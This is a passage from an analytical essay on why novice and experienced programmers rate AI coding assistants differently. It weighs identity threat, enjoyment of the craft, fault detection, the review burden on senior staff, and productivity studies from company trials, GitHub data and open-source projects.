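The average is a poor measure of both threat and usefulness. Across all 48 users, the largest drop, 1.73 points, was in searching documentation and forums, which many programmers would be glad to do less. But deep focus also fell by 1.23 points and control over the design of the code by 1.17, and these losses are closer to what the Danish engineers missed. Ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code hardly changed. The researchers decided to compare experience groups only after collecting the data, and call the comparison exploratory. Most of the students were in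 the less experienced group, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between university and work.

Pluralsight, a company that sells technical training, studied "AI Skill Threat", its term for developers' worry that their current skills will soon be obsolete. Engineers who believed strongly in competition and in displays of "innate brilliance" were more likely to report it. Novices can hold those beliefs as firmly as experienced programmers. If the beliefs affect AI Skill Threat more than years of programming do, it will explain differences between individuals better than differences between novices and experienced programmers.

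### Attachment to writing code

A programmer can judge an assistant accurately and still dislike what it does to the job. Orchard (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, divides programmers into "craft-lovers", who value the code and the writing of it, and "make-it-go people", who value what the program does. The two groups looked the same at work when everyone wrote code by hand, but they make different choices now that they can leave the writing to an agent.

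Orchard, who has been programming for more than 40 years, belongs to the second group. At seven, Orchard learned BASIC on a Commodore 64 to make things happen on the screen, and later learned assembly language because BASIC was too slow. When AI tools arrived, Orchard worried about losing the ability to tell whether code was right, but found that decades of reading code still helped. Orchard also still found the puzzles satisfying, though they were now about architecture and directing the assistant.

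Orchard contrasts this with two other programmers. James Randall, who also started at seven in the 1980s, finds the sense of discovery "compressed". Nolan Lawson mourns the feeling of shaping code by hand and the pride of having made it. Orchard and Randall have been programming for about the same time, so years of experience cannot explain the difference between them.

Simon Højberg, a principal frontend engineer, presents the craft-lovers' side in the October 2025 essay *The programmer identity crisis*. Højberg traces the wonder and "elegance of puzzle-solving" in programming back to the early hackers, and sees the identity built on these qualities as under threat. Højberg says programmers who write specifications for a swarm of agents become "mere operators". Conffab's reply, also titled *The Programmer Identity Crisis* (2025), argues that many developers have built their self-worth around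 writing code rather than solving problems. Its writer took decades to recognise that they preferred products to code.

Programmers can agree on how much time an assistant saves and still disagree about its usefulness because they have different preferences, without either being mistaken. Suppose an agent cuts a job from eight hours to six for two programmers. The first used to spend five of the eight hours absorbed in writing code, and now spends one of the six that way. The second only wanted the program and has two hours to spare. If a survey asks whether the tool is useful to them, they may give opposite answers even though they agree on every measurement. A trial that found a saving of three hours instead of two would give the first programmer no reason to enjoy the work more.

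It would, however, make that enjoyment more expensive. An employer who pays for working software may not want to pay for two extra hours of pleasant work, and Orchard remarks that programmers have been lucky to earn a living from their craft at all. The programmer and the employer then disagree about whose wishes should count, though they may agree on all the facts.

These preferences influence how people use the tools. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* cites a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues that asked 481 programmers how much they enjoyed five activities and how willing they were to delegate each to AI. They enjoyed building new features most and were least willing to delegate it. They were more willing to delegate writing tests, which they enjoyed less. A programmer may therefore use an assistant every day but not for the part of the job they enjoy most, even if it would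 do that part well.

Programmers who love the craft may be more common among veterans who still write code, because those who never much enjoyed it have had 20 years to move into management. No one seems to have measured this, though, and the accounts by Orchard and the writer at Conffab show that many long-serving programmers care mainly about results.

Some of the unhappiness has sources other than skill or the pleasure of writing code. Orchard grieves for the open web and worries about the job market. *A programmer's loss of a social identity* (2026) follows an earlier essay in which the same programmer described agony over where the industry's leaders were taking technology. A person can admit that a tool works and still refuse to use it because of who makes it.

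### Motives on both sides

Even if threat explains why veterans complain, their complaints may still be true. In a passage republished by Willison (2025), Højberg complains of colleagues who submit functions that nothing calls, invented additions to libraries, and obvious compilation errors. Højberg's feelings about the craft may explain the essay's tone, and perhaps the decision to write it, but anyone can open one of those pull requests and check whether the function is ever called.

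Haldar, in *AI resistance considered harmful (for programmers)*, calls people who mock the tools' output "AI dunkers" and compares them to programmers who once objected to compilers. The comparison is a fair warning to novices against dismissing a technology because of its early faults. But critics who misjudged where the technology was heading could still have been right about bugs in the code an early autocomplete tool produced.

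The best direct evidence on how experienced programmers misjudge AI tools counts against threat as an explanation. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, whereas a threatened expert should underestimate it. People who volunteer for a trial of AI tools may feel less threatened than most, so the result does not rule out a bias against the tools among other experienced programmers. Still, it is unsafe to assume that experienced programmers underrate the tools.

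Novices also have motives that could bias their view of coding agents. An agent lets them hand in work they could not have produced alone, which makes them look more capable than they are. They have a reason to think well of the code, because admitting that it is poor would mean admitting that their own contribution was poor. They may also have a reason to play down the agent's part and take the credit. Nobody has shown that either motive distorts novices' ratings, but the argument that veterans are biased also rests largely on the existence of a motive.

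Employers can also give any programmer a reason to use AI tools or praise them. In a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software consultancy Adaptavist, 52% said they used AI more than necessary because their organisation expected it, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work (Sugue, 2026, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*). Developers under this pressure have good reason to sound enthusiastic at work, whatever they think in private, and their frequent use of a tool is weak evidence that they find it helpful.

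### Juniors' fears about their careers

The threat explanation's assumption that veterans have the most to lose was doubtful in late 2026, at least with regard to jobs. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen by 20%. These figures do not show that AI caused the fall, but a junior looking for work could reasonably feel threatened by them.

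*'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'* (Woollacott, 2026) gives further results from the Adaptavist survey. Nearly half of the developers thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already harming their own progress. They mentioned a lack of hands-on learning, pressure on mid-career developers, and the shift from writing code to managing agents. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that junior workers are scared for their long-term careers.

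These fears are partly about income, but they can also be about identity in Petriglieri's sense, because someone who trains as a programmer and cannot get hired has no chance to enact that identity. Threat alone does not seem to make people sceptical. If it did, juniors should by now be at least as sceptical as veterans, but early-career developers were the most frequent users in Stack Overflow's February 2026 survey. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of interns and junior developers, cites interviews by Hibi (2025) with developers aged 16 to 25, who used AI in 70–80% of their programming activities.

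Juniors may use AI tools heavily without trusting them, particularly if they feel they have no choice. In the Adaptavist survey, 37% of developers worried that they could lose their job if they did not use AI, and that fear pushes people towards the tools. Fear of replacement also tends to go with a high opinion of the tools, because a junior who expects agents to take over entry-level work must think they can do it. A veteran can believe the same and feel safe if employers still pay veterans to decide whether the agents' code is fit to use.

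## Finding faults and paying for them

Experienced programmers may also find coding assistants less useful because they notice faults in the generated code that novices miss. Another possible explanation is that, in a team, the person who generates the code saves time while a colleague, often a senior one, spends time reviewing it. The reviewer then has to deal with any faults the author missed.

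### One tool, two impressions

Suppose that Tom, the first-year programmer, and Marta, the veteran, each receive the same 100 suggestions from an assistant, and 20 of them are faulty. Tom notices 5 of the faults and Marta notices 16. The tool then looks 95% sound to Tom and 84% sound to Marta. The true figure is 80%, so both think too well of it, but Tom is much further off. In general,

apparent soundness = 1 − *f* × *d*

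where *f* is the share of suggestions that are faulty and *d* is the share of those faults that the person notices. The gap between two people is *f* multiplied by the difference in their detection rates, which here is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.25), or 11 points. If a better model got only 4 suggestions in 100 wrong, the gap would shrink to about 2 points even if Tom learned nothing. On this explanation, the two groups' opinions should have moved closer together as the tools improved.

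However, a low rating doesn't prove that a programmer is good at finding faults. If Marta also rejected 10 of the 80 sound suggestions because she disliked their style, she would judge 74% of the suggestions sound and underrate the tool. When the program fails, Tom will learn about some of the faults he missed. But if the failure comes three weeks after he accepted the suggestion, and a colleague fixes it, he may never connect the failure with the suggestion.

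### Detection by experience

No good study seems to have directly compared how many faults novices and veterans find in the same generated code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, report that no study had measured how the gap between people's confidence in AI-assisted code and its actual quality varies with experience. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) comes close, because students and 14 professionals reviewed the same AI-generated repairs. But it tested which of several good repairs they preferred, so it doesn't show whether they could spot a bad one. It also cites a study in which students were a valid substitute for professionals in security research, which is a reason not to assume a large gap between the two groups.

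A small experiment found the difference in opinion we would expect from the example. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers rated AI-written explanations of faults in novices' programs. The five with one year of experience gave higher ratings on all five measures than the five with three years. The researchers attribute this to critical thinking that develops with experience. But the ratings can't show whether the stricter group found real errors or was just harder to please, and few people would consider three years enough to make someone a veteran programmer.

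Knowing about a particular kind of fault may matter more than years of programming. In coding sessions for a 2026 security study, a developer with about 18 months of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw, the kind that lets users act without permission. More senior participants missed it. One of the more experienced developers found other weaknesses by questioning the assistant systematically once the code was finished. The study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, attributes both results to security knowledge and deliberate checking rather than seniority. Tom could therefore be better than Marta at finding holes in a login page without knowing why her pump needs a two-second pause.

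The survey by Fawzy and colleagues fits the explanation less well. It covered 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were professional developers, a third novices and a third non-developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Less experienced people were more likely to ask the AI to try again than to debug the code themselves. Yet all three groups gave the code's quality broadly similar ratings. If the professionals noticed many more faults, they should have rated it lower.

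Professionals may also receive better code, since the survey found that they gave the AI more context, which should reduce faults. A novice who notices 40% of the faults in code that is 20% faulty would think 92% of it is sound, and so would a professional who notices 80% of the faults in code that is 10% faulty. The two groups can therefore rate the tool equally despite a large difference in skill. Equal ratings would also be likely if everyone had read the same warnings about AI-written code.

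### Learning to find faults

Programmers learn to find faults partly by making mistakes and fixing them, and an assistant can take away some of that practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested this. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

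Anthropic reports that the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the assistant had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they got better at debugging.

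Results varied widely with how people used the assistant, which the average does not show. The researchers sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by what they did in the screen recordings.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
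| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

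The trial is also weaker evidence about novices than it first appears, because although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four had three years' experience or less. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so experienced programmers who learn a new library through an assistant also seem to lose some of the same practice. Marta has an advantage because she learned most of what she knows before the assistants existed.

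Students are closer to novices in the usual sense. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales three introductory tasks in C. Some could use ChatGPT and the others an ordinary web search. Among the 55 students analysed, those with ChatGPT scored 89% for their code, against 69% for the others. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their solutions. The ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, against 53% and 52% for the other group. Neither group forgot much in between, so the ChatGPT users had apparently taken in less to begin with. The ChatGPT users regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the other group.

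Not all studies find this effect. Bergh and Vassar cite an early experiment on novices learning Python, in which AI assistance had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later. Recalling how a program works is also a different skill from finding its faults, but a student who can't say what a function does with an empty input is unlikely to notice that it does the wrong thing. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished code would also have chosen the wrong group to check it.

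*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) observed first-year students using Copilot for the first time, when it was still an autocomplete tool. Some students accepted a wrong suggestion, then another that followed from it, and became lost, which the study calls "drifting". Others spent their effort "shepherding" Copilot towards a solution instead of writing code themselves. Most expected the tool to make them faster, but students also worried about not understanding the code. Agents now run the code and correct many such errors before anybody sees them, but a wrong assumption that causes no error message can still spread in the same way, and through many more files.

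Some employers rely on senior staff to catch what juniors miss. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how this works under Adrian Harwood, head of research software engineering at the University of Manchester. Senior engineers there review juniors' pull requests, including AI-written code, and point out problems that the juniors may not yet have the experience to see. This protects the software and teaches the juniors, but it takes up the seniors' time.

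### Who saves time and who spends it

Suppose an agent saves Tom 60 minutes on a change, but Marta takes 40 minutes longer to review it than if Tom had written the code himself. Tom says the agent saved him an hour, and Marta says it added 40 minutes to her review. Both are right, but neither would report the team's net saving of 20 minutes.

Senior programmers often review for several people. If five juniors each submit one such change a day, together they save 300 minutes and Marta loses 200. The team still saves time overall, and five of its six members would recommend the tool. But the employer gains only if an hour of Marta's time is worth less than one and a half times an hour of a junior's. If it is worth twice as much, her 200 lost minutes count as 400, more than the 300 the juniors saved.

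Some of the extra reviewing time comes from missed faults. In the first example, Tom missed 15 of the 20 faults and passed them on. If Marta catches four-fifths of those and takes 20 minutes to track down and explain each one, she spends four hours on 12 faults. The other three reach the finished product. Tom may also be unable to tell her why the code works as it does, because he never had to decide how it should work.

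Marta has to spend time checking because of her place in the team, not because she is experienced. A veteran who works alone with an agent saves time on writing but spends time on checking. A junior who has to review a senior colleague's generated code is in Marta's position. If this explanation is right, veterans should complain more about other people's generated code than about their own. In interviews for *Beyond the Commit*, developers at the bank BNY Mellon, including early-career staff, raised ease of peer review as one of six factors to consider when judging an assistant's effect on productivity. The times reported in such accounts are also uncertain, because developers in METR's first trial believed they had saved time when they had lost it.

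### From written code to released software

If reviewing code takes up much of the time that assistants save in writing it, companies that adopt them should produce much more code but only a little more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this at 718 firms, using records of about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted the tools at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, with firms that had not yet adopted a tool as the comparison.

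Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, pull requests by 23% and commits (saved sets of changes) by 20%. Earlier assistants raised them by 12%, 5% and 9% respectively, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting completed tasks and projects in the firms' planning systems. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but not significantly, and the estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tasks did not become longer either, according to a statistical model's predictions from their records.

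Code review accounts for much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A backlog would lengthen the wait for a review, but it would not by itself make reviewers send back a larger share of changes. The evidence is still compatible with a gain in output of up to 12%, which many companies would welcome.

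*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains from AI tools similarly shrank between writing code and releasing it. The study compared adopters among more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits rose 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% when they also added agents that work unsupervised. But developers who had adopted all three worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for users. The number of new apps in app stores also grew, but total use of new apps did not.

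The researchers attribute this to the human work that remains after the code is written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to deal with it. METR's formula for AI researchers models work differently but uses the same kind of measure. With an elasticity of 0.25, that formula implies that someone who used to spend a quarter of the week coding would produce 36% more if coding became ten times as fast, and only 47% more if coding took no time at all.

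Reviewing is only part of that remaining work, which also includes deciding what to build and preparing a launch. A release may also contain more than it used to, so counting releases could understate the gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary of the study, adds that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. The firm records that Chen and Stratton used are stronger evidence that the burden falls on reviewers in particular, because they cover the reviews themselves.

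### Core contributors in open source

More reviewing at a company doesn't necessarily mean that its senior staff do it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, examined how the work was divided in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed the tool for five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared people who worked in those languages with people who used seven others, such as Java and C, over the year before and the year after the release. They classed the quarter of contributors with the most commits before the preview as "core".

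After the preview, core contributors in the endorsed languages reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Authors also made 2.4% more follow-up changes to their pull requests, adjusted for the number of requests. These results fit the story of Tom and Marta, in which less active contributors write more and core contributors clean up after them.

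The amounts fit less well. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor would review about 10 more pull requests a year and make 164 fewer commits. These contributors had averaged 976 commits a year, so 164 commits is about two months of their normal output. Ten reviews are very unlikely to take two months, so most of the drop probably had another cause. People chosen because they were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, with or without Copilot. Comparing them with equally busy people in the other languages would remove this effect, but it is not clear from the equations that Xu and colleagues did this.

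The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. "Core" means active in the project before the preview, so it reflects familiarity with the code more than years of programming.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), another study of Copilot, found that core developers' code contributions rose by 6.1%, whereas Xu found a decline. Peripheral developers' contributions rose by 5.4%. The time needed to coordinate contributions also rose, by 6.7% for core developers and 5.3% for peripheral ones. In both studies, Copilot brought more work on other people's code. The claim that this work displaced core developers' own programming rests on the weaker of Xu's results, and both studies predate the spread of coding agents.

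### Tests and automated review

Software can do some of the checking. Suppose automatic tests expose 15 of the 20 faults in the first example, and the agent fixes those 15 before anyone reads the code. At the same rates as before, Tom notices about one of the remaining five faults and Marta notices four, so the tool looks 99% sound to him and 96% sound to her. The gap falls from 11 points to about 3, and Marta has far less to send back.

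This works only if the tests check the right things. An agent that misunderstands a request can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated software, reports that AI-written tests that run and pass still detect fewer faults than tests written by people. A novice who sees the tests pass may therefore become more confident in the code with little added reason to be.

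A second AI can also review the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Anthropic's Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. But each function came with a description of what it should do, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. When finding the bug required knowledge of the field the code was written for, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five runs, Claude missed this error, flagged something else, and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range of success rates.

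Fifteen planted bugs are too few to establish a general success rate, but the results suggest that AI reviewers, like coding agents, lack knowledge that veterans haven't written down. Once Marta records the reason for the two-second pause, Tom, the AI reviewer and the tests can all use it every time.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which someone has to recognise. In *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much better than students at finding bugs in faulty code, but they reported many minor "bugs" in correct code. Current models find far more bugs, but *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI is still better at finding bugs than at working out which of its findings are real.

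False alarms make up a larger share of an AI reviewer's warnings as the code improves. Suppose it flags 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 changes are faulty, it gives 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones. If only 5 are faulty, it gives 4 or 5 correct warnings and 9 or 10 false ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings are wrong. An experienced programmer can dismiss a false alarm quickly, while a novice may change code that was correct.

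AI tools have both helped and burdened the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In a talk in February 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the project had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools, including some that older analysis programs could not have detected. He added that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". Xu and colleagues report that curl had stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws the month before, because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' attention and leading to nothing.

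Reports of time saved by automated review are mixed. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) found that four of nine expert developers who used an early tool for 15 days said it saved them time. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, compared 18 of its own developers who used the AI reviewer Bugbot with 54 who did not, between January and March 2026. Bugbot users submitted 38.2 pull requests each, against 18.4 for the others, and waited 0.2 hours for a first review, against 0.6. But their changes took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, against 5.5. Jellyfish believes the extra pull requests increased competition for human reviewers.

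Bugbot users submitted more pull requests but much less code. Their pull requests averaged 268 lines and the non-users' averaged 1,481, which comes to about 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user. Those figures therefore don't show that Bugbot doubled anyone's output. Small changes are easier to review, which could be a benefit of using Bugbot, but developers who already preferred to work in small steps may have been more likely to choose it.

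The fullest evidence on automated review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal after ten months, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

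Quality did not visibly suffer, as the company did not undo a larger share of changes or make more fixes after merging them. This is the best evidence so far that a company can accept far more generated code without a matching rise in failures. However, conditions were unusually favourable, because everyone had paid AI tools and could use them without limits. These measures also count only faults that someone has noticed and acted on. A duplicated tax calculation like the one in Tom's refund report would not count until the tax law changed.

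The company's reviewers may not have worked longer hours either. Someone who used to spend 30 minutes on each of 10 pull requests can review 20 in the same five hours by spending 15 minutes on each. A veteran who does this spends no extra time reviewing colleagues' generated code, but gives each change half as much attention and relies on the automated reviewer for the rest.

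## Who gains more when the effect is measured

Studies measuring the gains from coding assistants have produced conflicting results on whether novice or experienced programmers gain more. In company trials of an autocomplete tool in 2022 and 2023, newer and more junior employees appeared to gain most. In a study of public code written up to the end of 2024, only experienced developers gained. The studies covered different tools, measures and people, and some of these differences are big enough to produce opposite results.

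Novices could gain more from an assistant because it supplies knowledge they lack, but experienced programmers could gain more because they are better at deciding what to ask for and noticing when the work is going wrong. An experienced programmer might stop an agent five minutes after it misreads a task, while a novice might follow it until the evening. Evidence from other occupations is also divided. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* that the least skilled workers gained most from language models in customer support and professional writing, but that the most productive gained most among entrepreneurs.

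### Early evidence for novices

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled experiment with GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. The researchers asked 95 programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible and gave Copilot to one group, which needed 55.8% less time than the other. The effect varied between kinds of programmer, and the researchers thought Copilot showed promise for helping people move into software careers.

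The task gave experienced programmers little chance to benefit from their experience. Public examples of JavaScript web servers are plentiful, and participants didn't need to know an existing codebase or its unwritten rules. The experiment also rewarded speed and didn't penalize code that would be hard to change a year later. Its 95 participants were too few for precise comparisons between subgroups. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

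*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) also concluded that less experienced developers benefited more from Copilot. It classed developers as less experienced if their activity was below the median, which could include a veteran who spends most of the week in meetings. It also measured productivity by the share of suggestions that developers accepted, which was about 30% in the first three months. Novices who can't see what is wrong with suggestions will accept more of them, which this measure would count as a larger benefit.

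### Field trials at three companies

Cui and colleagues analysed much larger trials, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which of their developers could use Copilot first. The trials measured ordinary work over several weeks or months. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%.

| Company | Trial period | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
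|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals are wide partly because many developers who could use Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails in February 2023 brought the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore compared everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't, and scaled up the difference. Over the first 29 weeks, the invited group completed 3.9% more pull requests. The invitation had raised the share of developers using Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average, so the estimated effect on those who used it because of the invitation was 3.9% divided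 by 0.18, or about 22%. This method keeps the advantage of random assignment but magnifies the noise along with the effect. The main estimates also give more weight to the weeks in which the two groups' use of Copilot differed most.

Pull requests are also an irregular measure. The average Microsoft developer completed 0.86 a week, and in 63% of weeks a developer completed none. A gain of 27% is therefore about one extra pull request a month. Including an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after large layoffs, lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

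Only Microsoft provided developers' hiring dates and ranks. The researchers split its developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. They also split them by rank and by previous output. A build, in the last column, is an attempt to turn the code into a program that runs.

| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter service | +39% | +27% | +35% |
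| Longer service | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior rank | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior rank | +7% | +16% | +13% |
| Lower previous output | +33% | +28% | +30% |
| Higher previous output | +24% | +14% | +18% |

In all nine comparisons, the newer, more junior or less productive group gained more, but none of the gaps is statistically significant. The gap in pull requests between newer and longer-serving developers is 26 points. A gap that large would arise about one time in five even if Copilot helped both groups equally, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −15 to +67 points. The nine comparisons also involve the same people and closely related measures, so they are not independent evidence.

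Other analyses of the same data show a clearer gap. When Cui and colleagues weighted every week equally, pull requests rose by 31% among developers with shorter service and fell by 18% among those with longer service, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. This makes the direction of the gap more believable than the main analysis alone does. But the estimate for longer-serving developers moves from +13% to −18% when the weighting changes, so it is unclear how much they gained, or whether they gained at all.

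Part of the gap by length of service may reflect who kept using the tool. The researchers counted people as users from the first time they tried Copilot, and longer-serving developers were more likely to stop using it. If Copilot raised everyone's output by 20% while they used it, and 90% of newer developers but only 65% of longer-serving ones continued, the measured gains would be 18% and 13%. Different rates of continued use could make equal gains measure as 39% and 13% only if newer developers were three times as likely to continue. They also can't explain the gap by rank, since junior and senior developers were about equally likely to continue.

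### Public code and the case for veterans

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found, by contrast, that experienced developers produced more with AI, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. The study covered more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. AI had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6% overall. Experienced developers also moved more readily into new areas of software.

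Programmers rarely label AI-written code, so Daniotti and colleagues had to train a classifier to recognise it, as they describe in a 2025 draft of the paper. They collected functions from 2018, before models could write useful code, so people must have written them. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did much the same job, one written by a person and one by a model. The researchers then trained a neural network on the pairs, using features such as the names in the code, its comments and the way data moved through it. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the draft's version of the classifier gave the AI-written one the higher score about 96% of the time.

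The researchers then compared each developer's output in quarters with different shares of AI-written code, after removing changes that affected everyone. A developer who made 100 commits in a quarter without AI would be expected to make about 104 in a quarter with the average American share of AI-written code. Comparing developers with themselves avoids the common error of judging a tool effective because productive people happen to like it.

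Experienced programmers gained more from AI, even though novices used it more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, but that the gains were "driven exclusively by experienced users". If each AI-written function had increased everyone's output by the same amount, novices would have gained about 1.4 times as much as experienced programmers.

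This is the best evidence that experience makes AI-written code more productive, but it is weaker on cause and effect than a randomised trial. Developers chose when to use AI, and novices may turn to it when they are struggling. For example, a novice might make 30 commits in an easy quarter without AI and 24 in a hard quarter with it. If the novice would have made only 20 in the hard quarter without AI, then AI raised output by 20%, but comparing the two quarters would show a 20% fall. If veterans mostly use AI when a project is going well, the same bias would exaggerate their gains. This difference in study design could reverse the result, although nobody has shown that it did. According to the draft, the method is not designed to identify causal effects.

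Classifier errors tend to shrink the estimated effect, and would shrink it more for novices if their code is harder to classify. Novices may also have gained something even though their estimated gain was not statistically significant.

The two studies' average gains of 26% and 3.6% conflict less than they appear to. Commits in the company trials rose by 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6% to +33%, and Daniotti's 3.6% is well within that range. The studies' findings on experience are harder to reconcile.

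### Experience with coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor's coding agent in 2025. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary of the research in the newsletter RDEL, reports that they merged 39% more code changes each week after the agent became the default way of generating code. They did not undo significantly more changes over the following six months. The 39% estimate compares 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not.

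Sarkar found that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, even after adjusting for role, sector and seniority. If the same increase applied throughout a career, and a beginner accepted 50 of 100 changes, someone with 20 more years of experience would accept about 60. Less experienced workers, however, accepted autocomplete suggestions more often.

The instructions people gave the agent may explain this. LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages asked for code, while more experienced programmers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation. Marta might ask for a plan and correct a wrong assumption about tax before the agent writes any code. The code would then be more likely to be worth accepting. Experienced programmers may also choose tasks that suit an agent better, or accept nearly correct code because they can easily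 fix it.

Acceptance doesn't fully measure benefit. A veteran could accept more of an agent's code than a novice and still save less time, because the veteran would have written it quickly anyway. The 39% increase applies to whole organisations, so it doesn't show which programmers' output grew.

Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers had the largest percentage gains in output with each kind of tool. They divided developers into four groups by how many commits they had made before adopting the tool. The table compares the least and most active groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The extra commits are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each group's average by its percentage gain.

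| Tool | Least active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits | Most active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | 0.9 | +85% | 0.8 | 24.4 | +21% | 5.1 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer (2025) | 0.4 | +217% | 0.9 | 20.7 | +62% | 12.8 |
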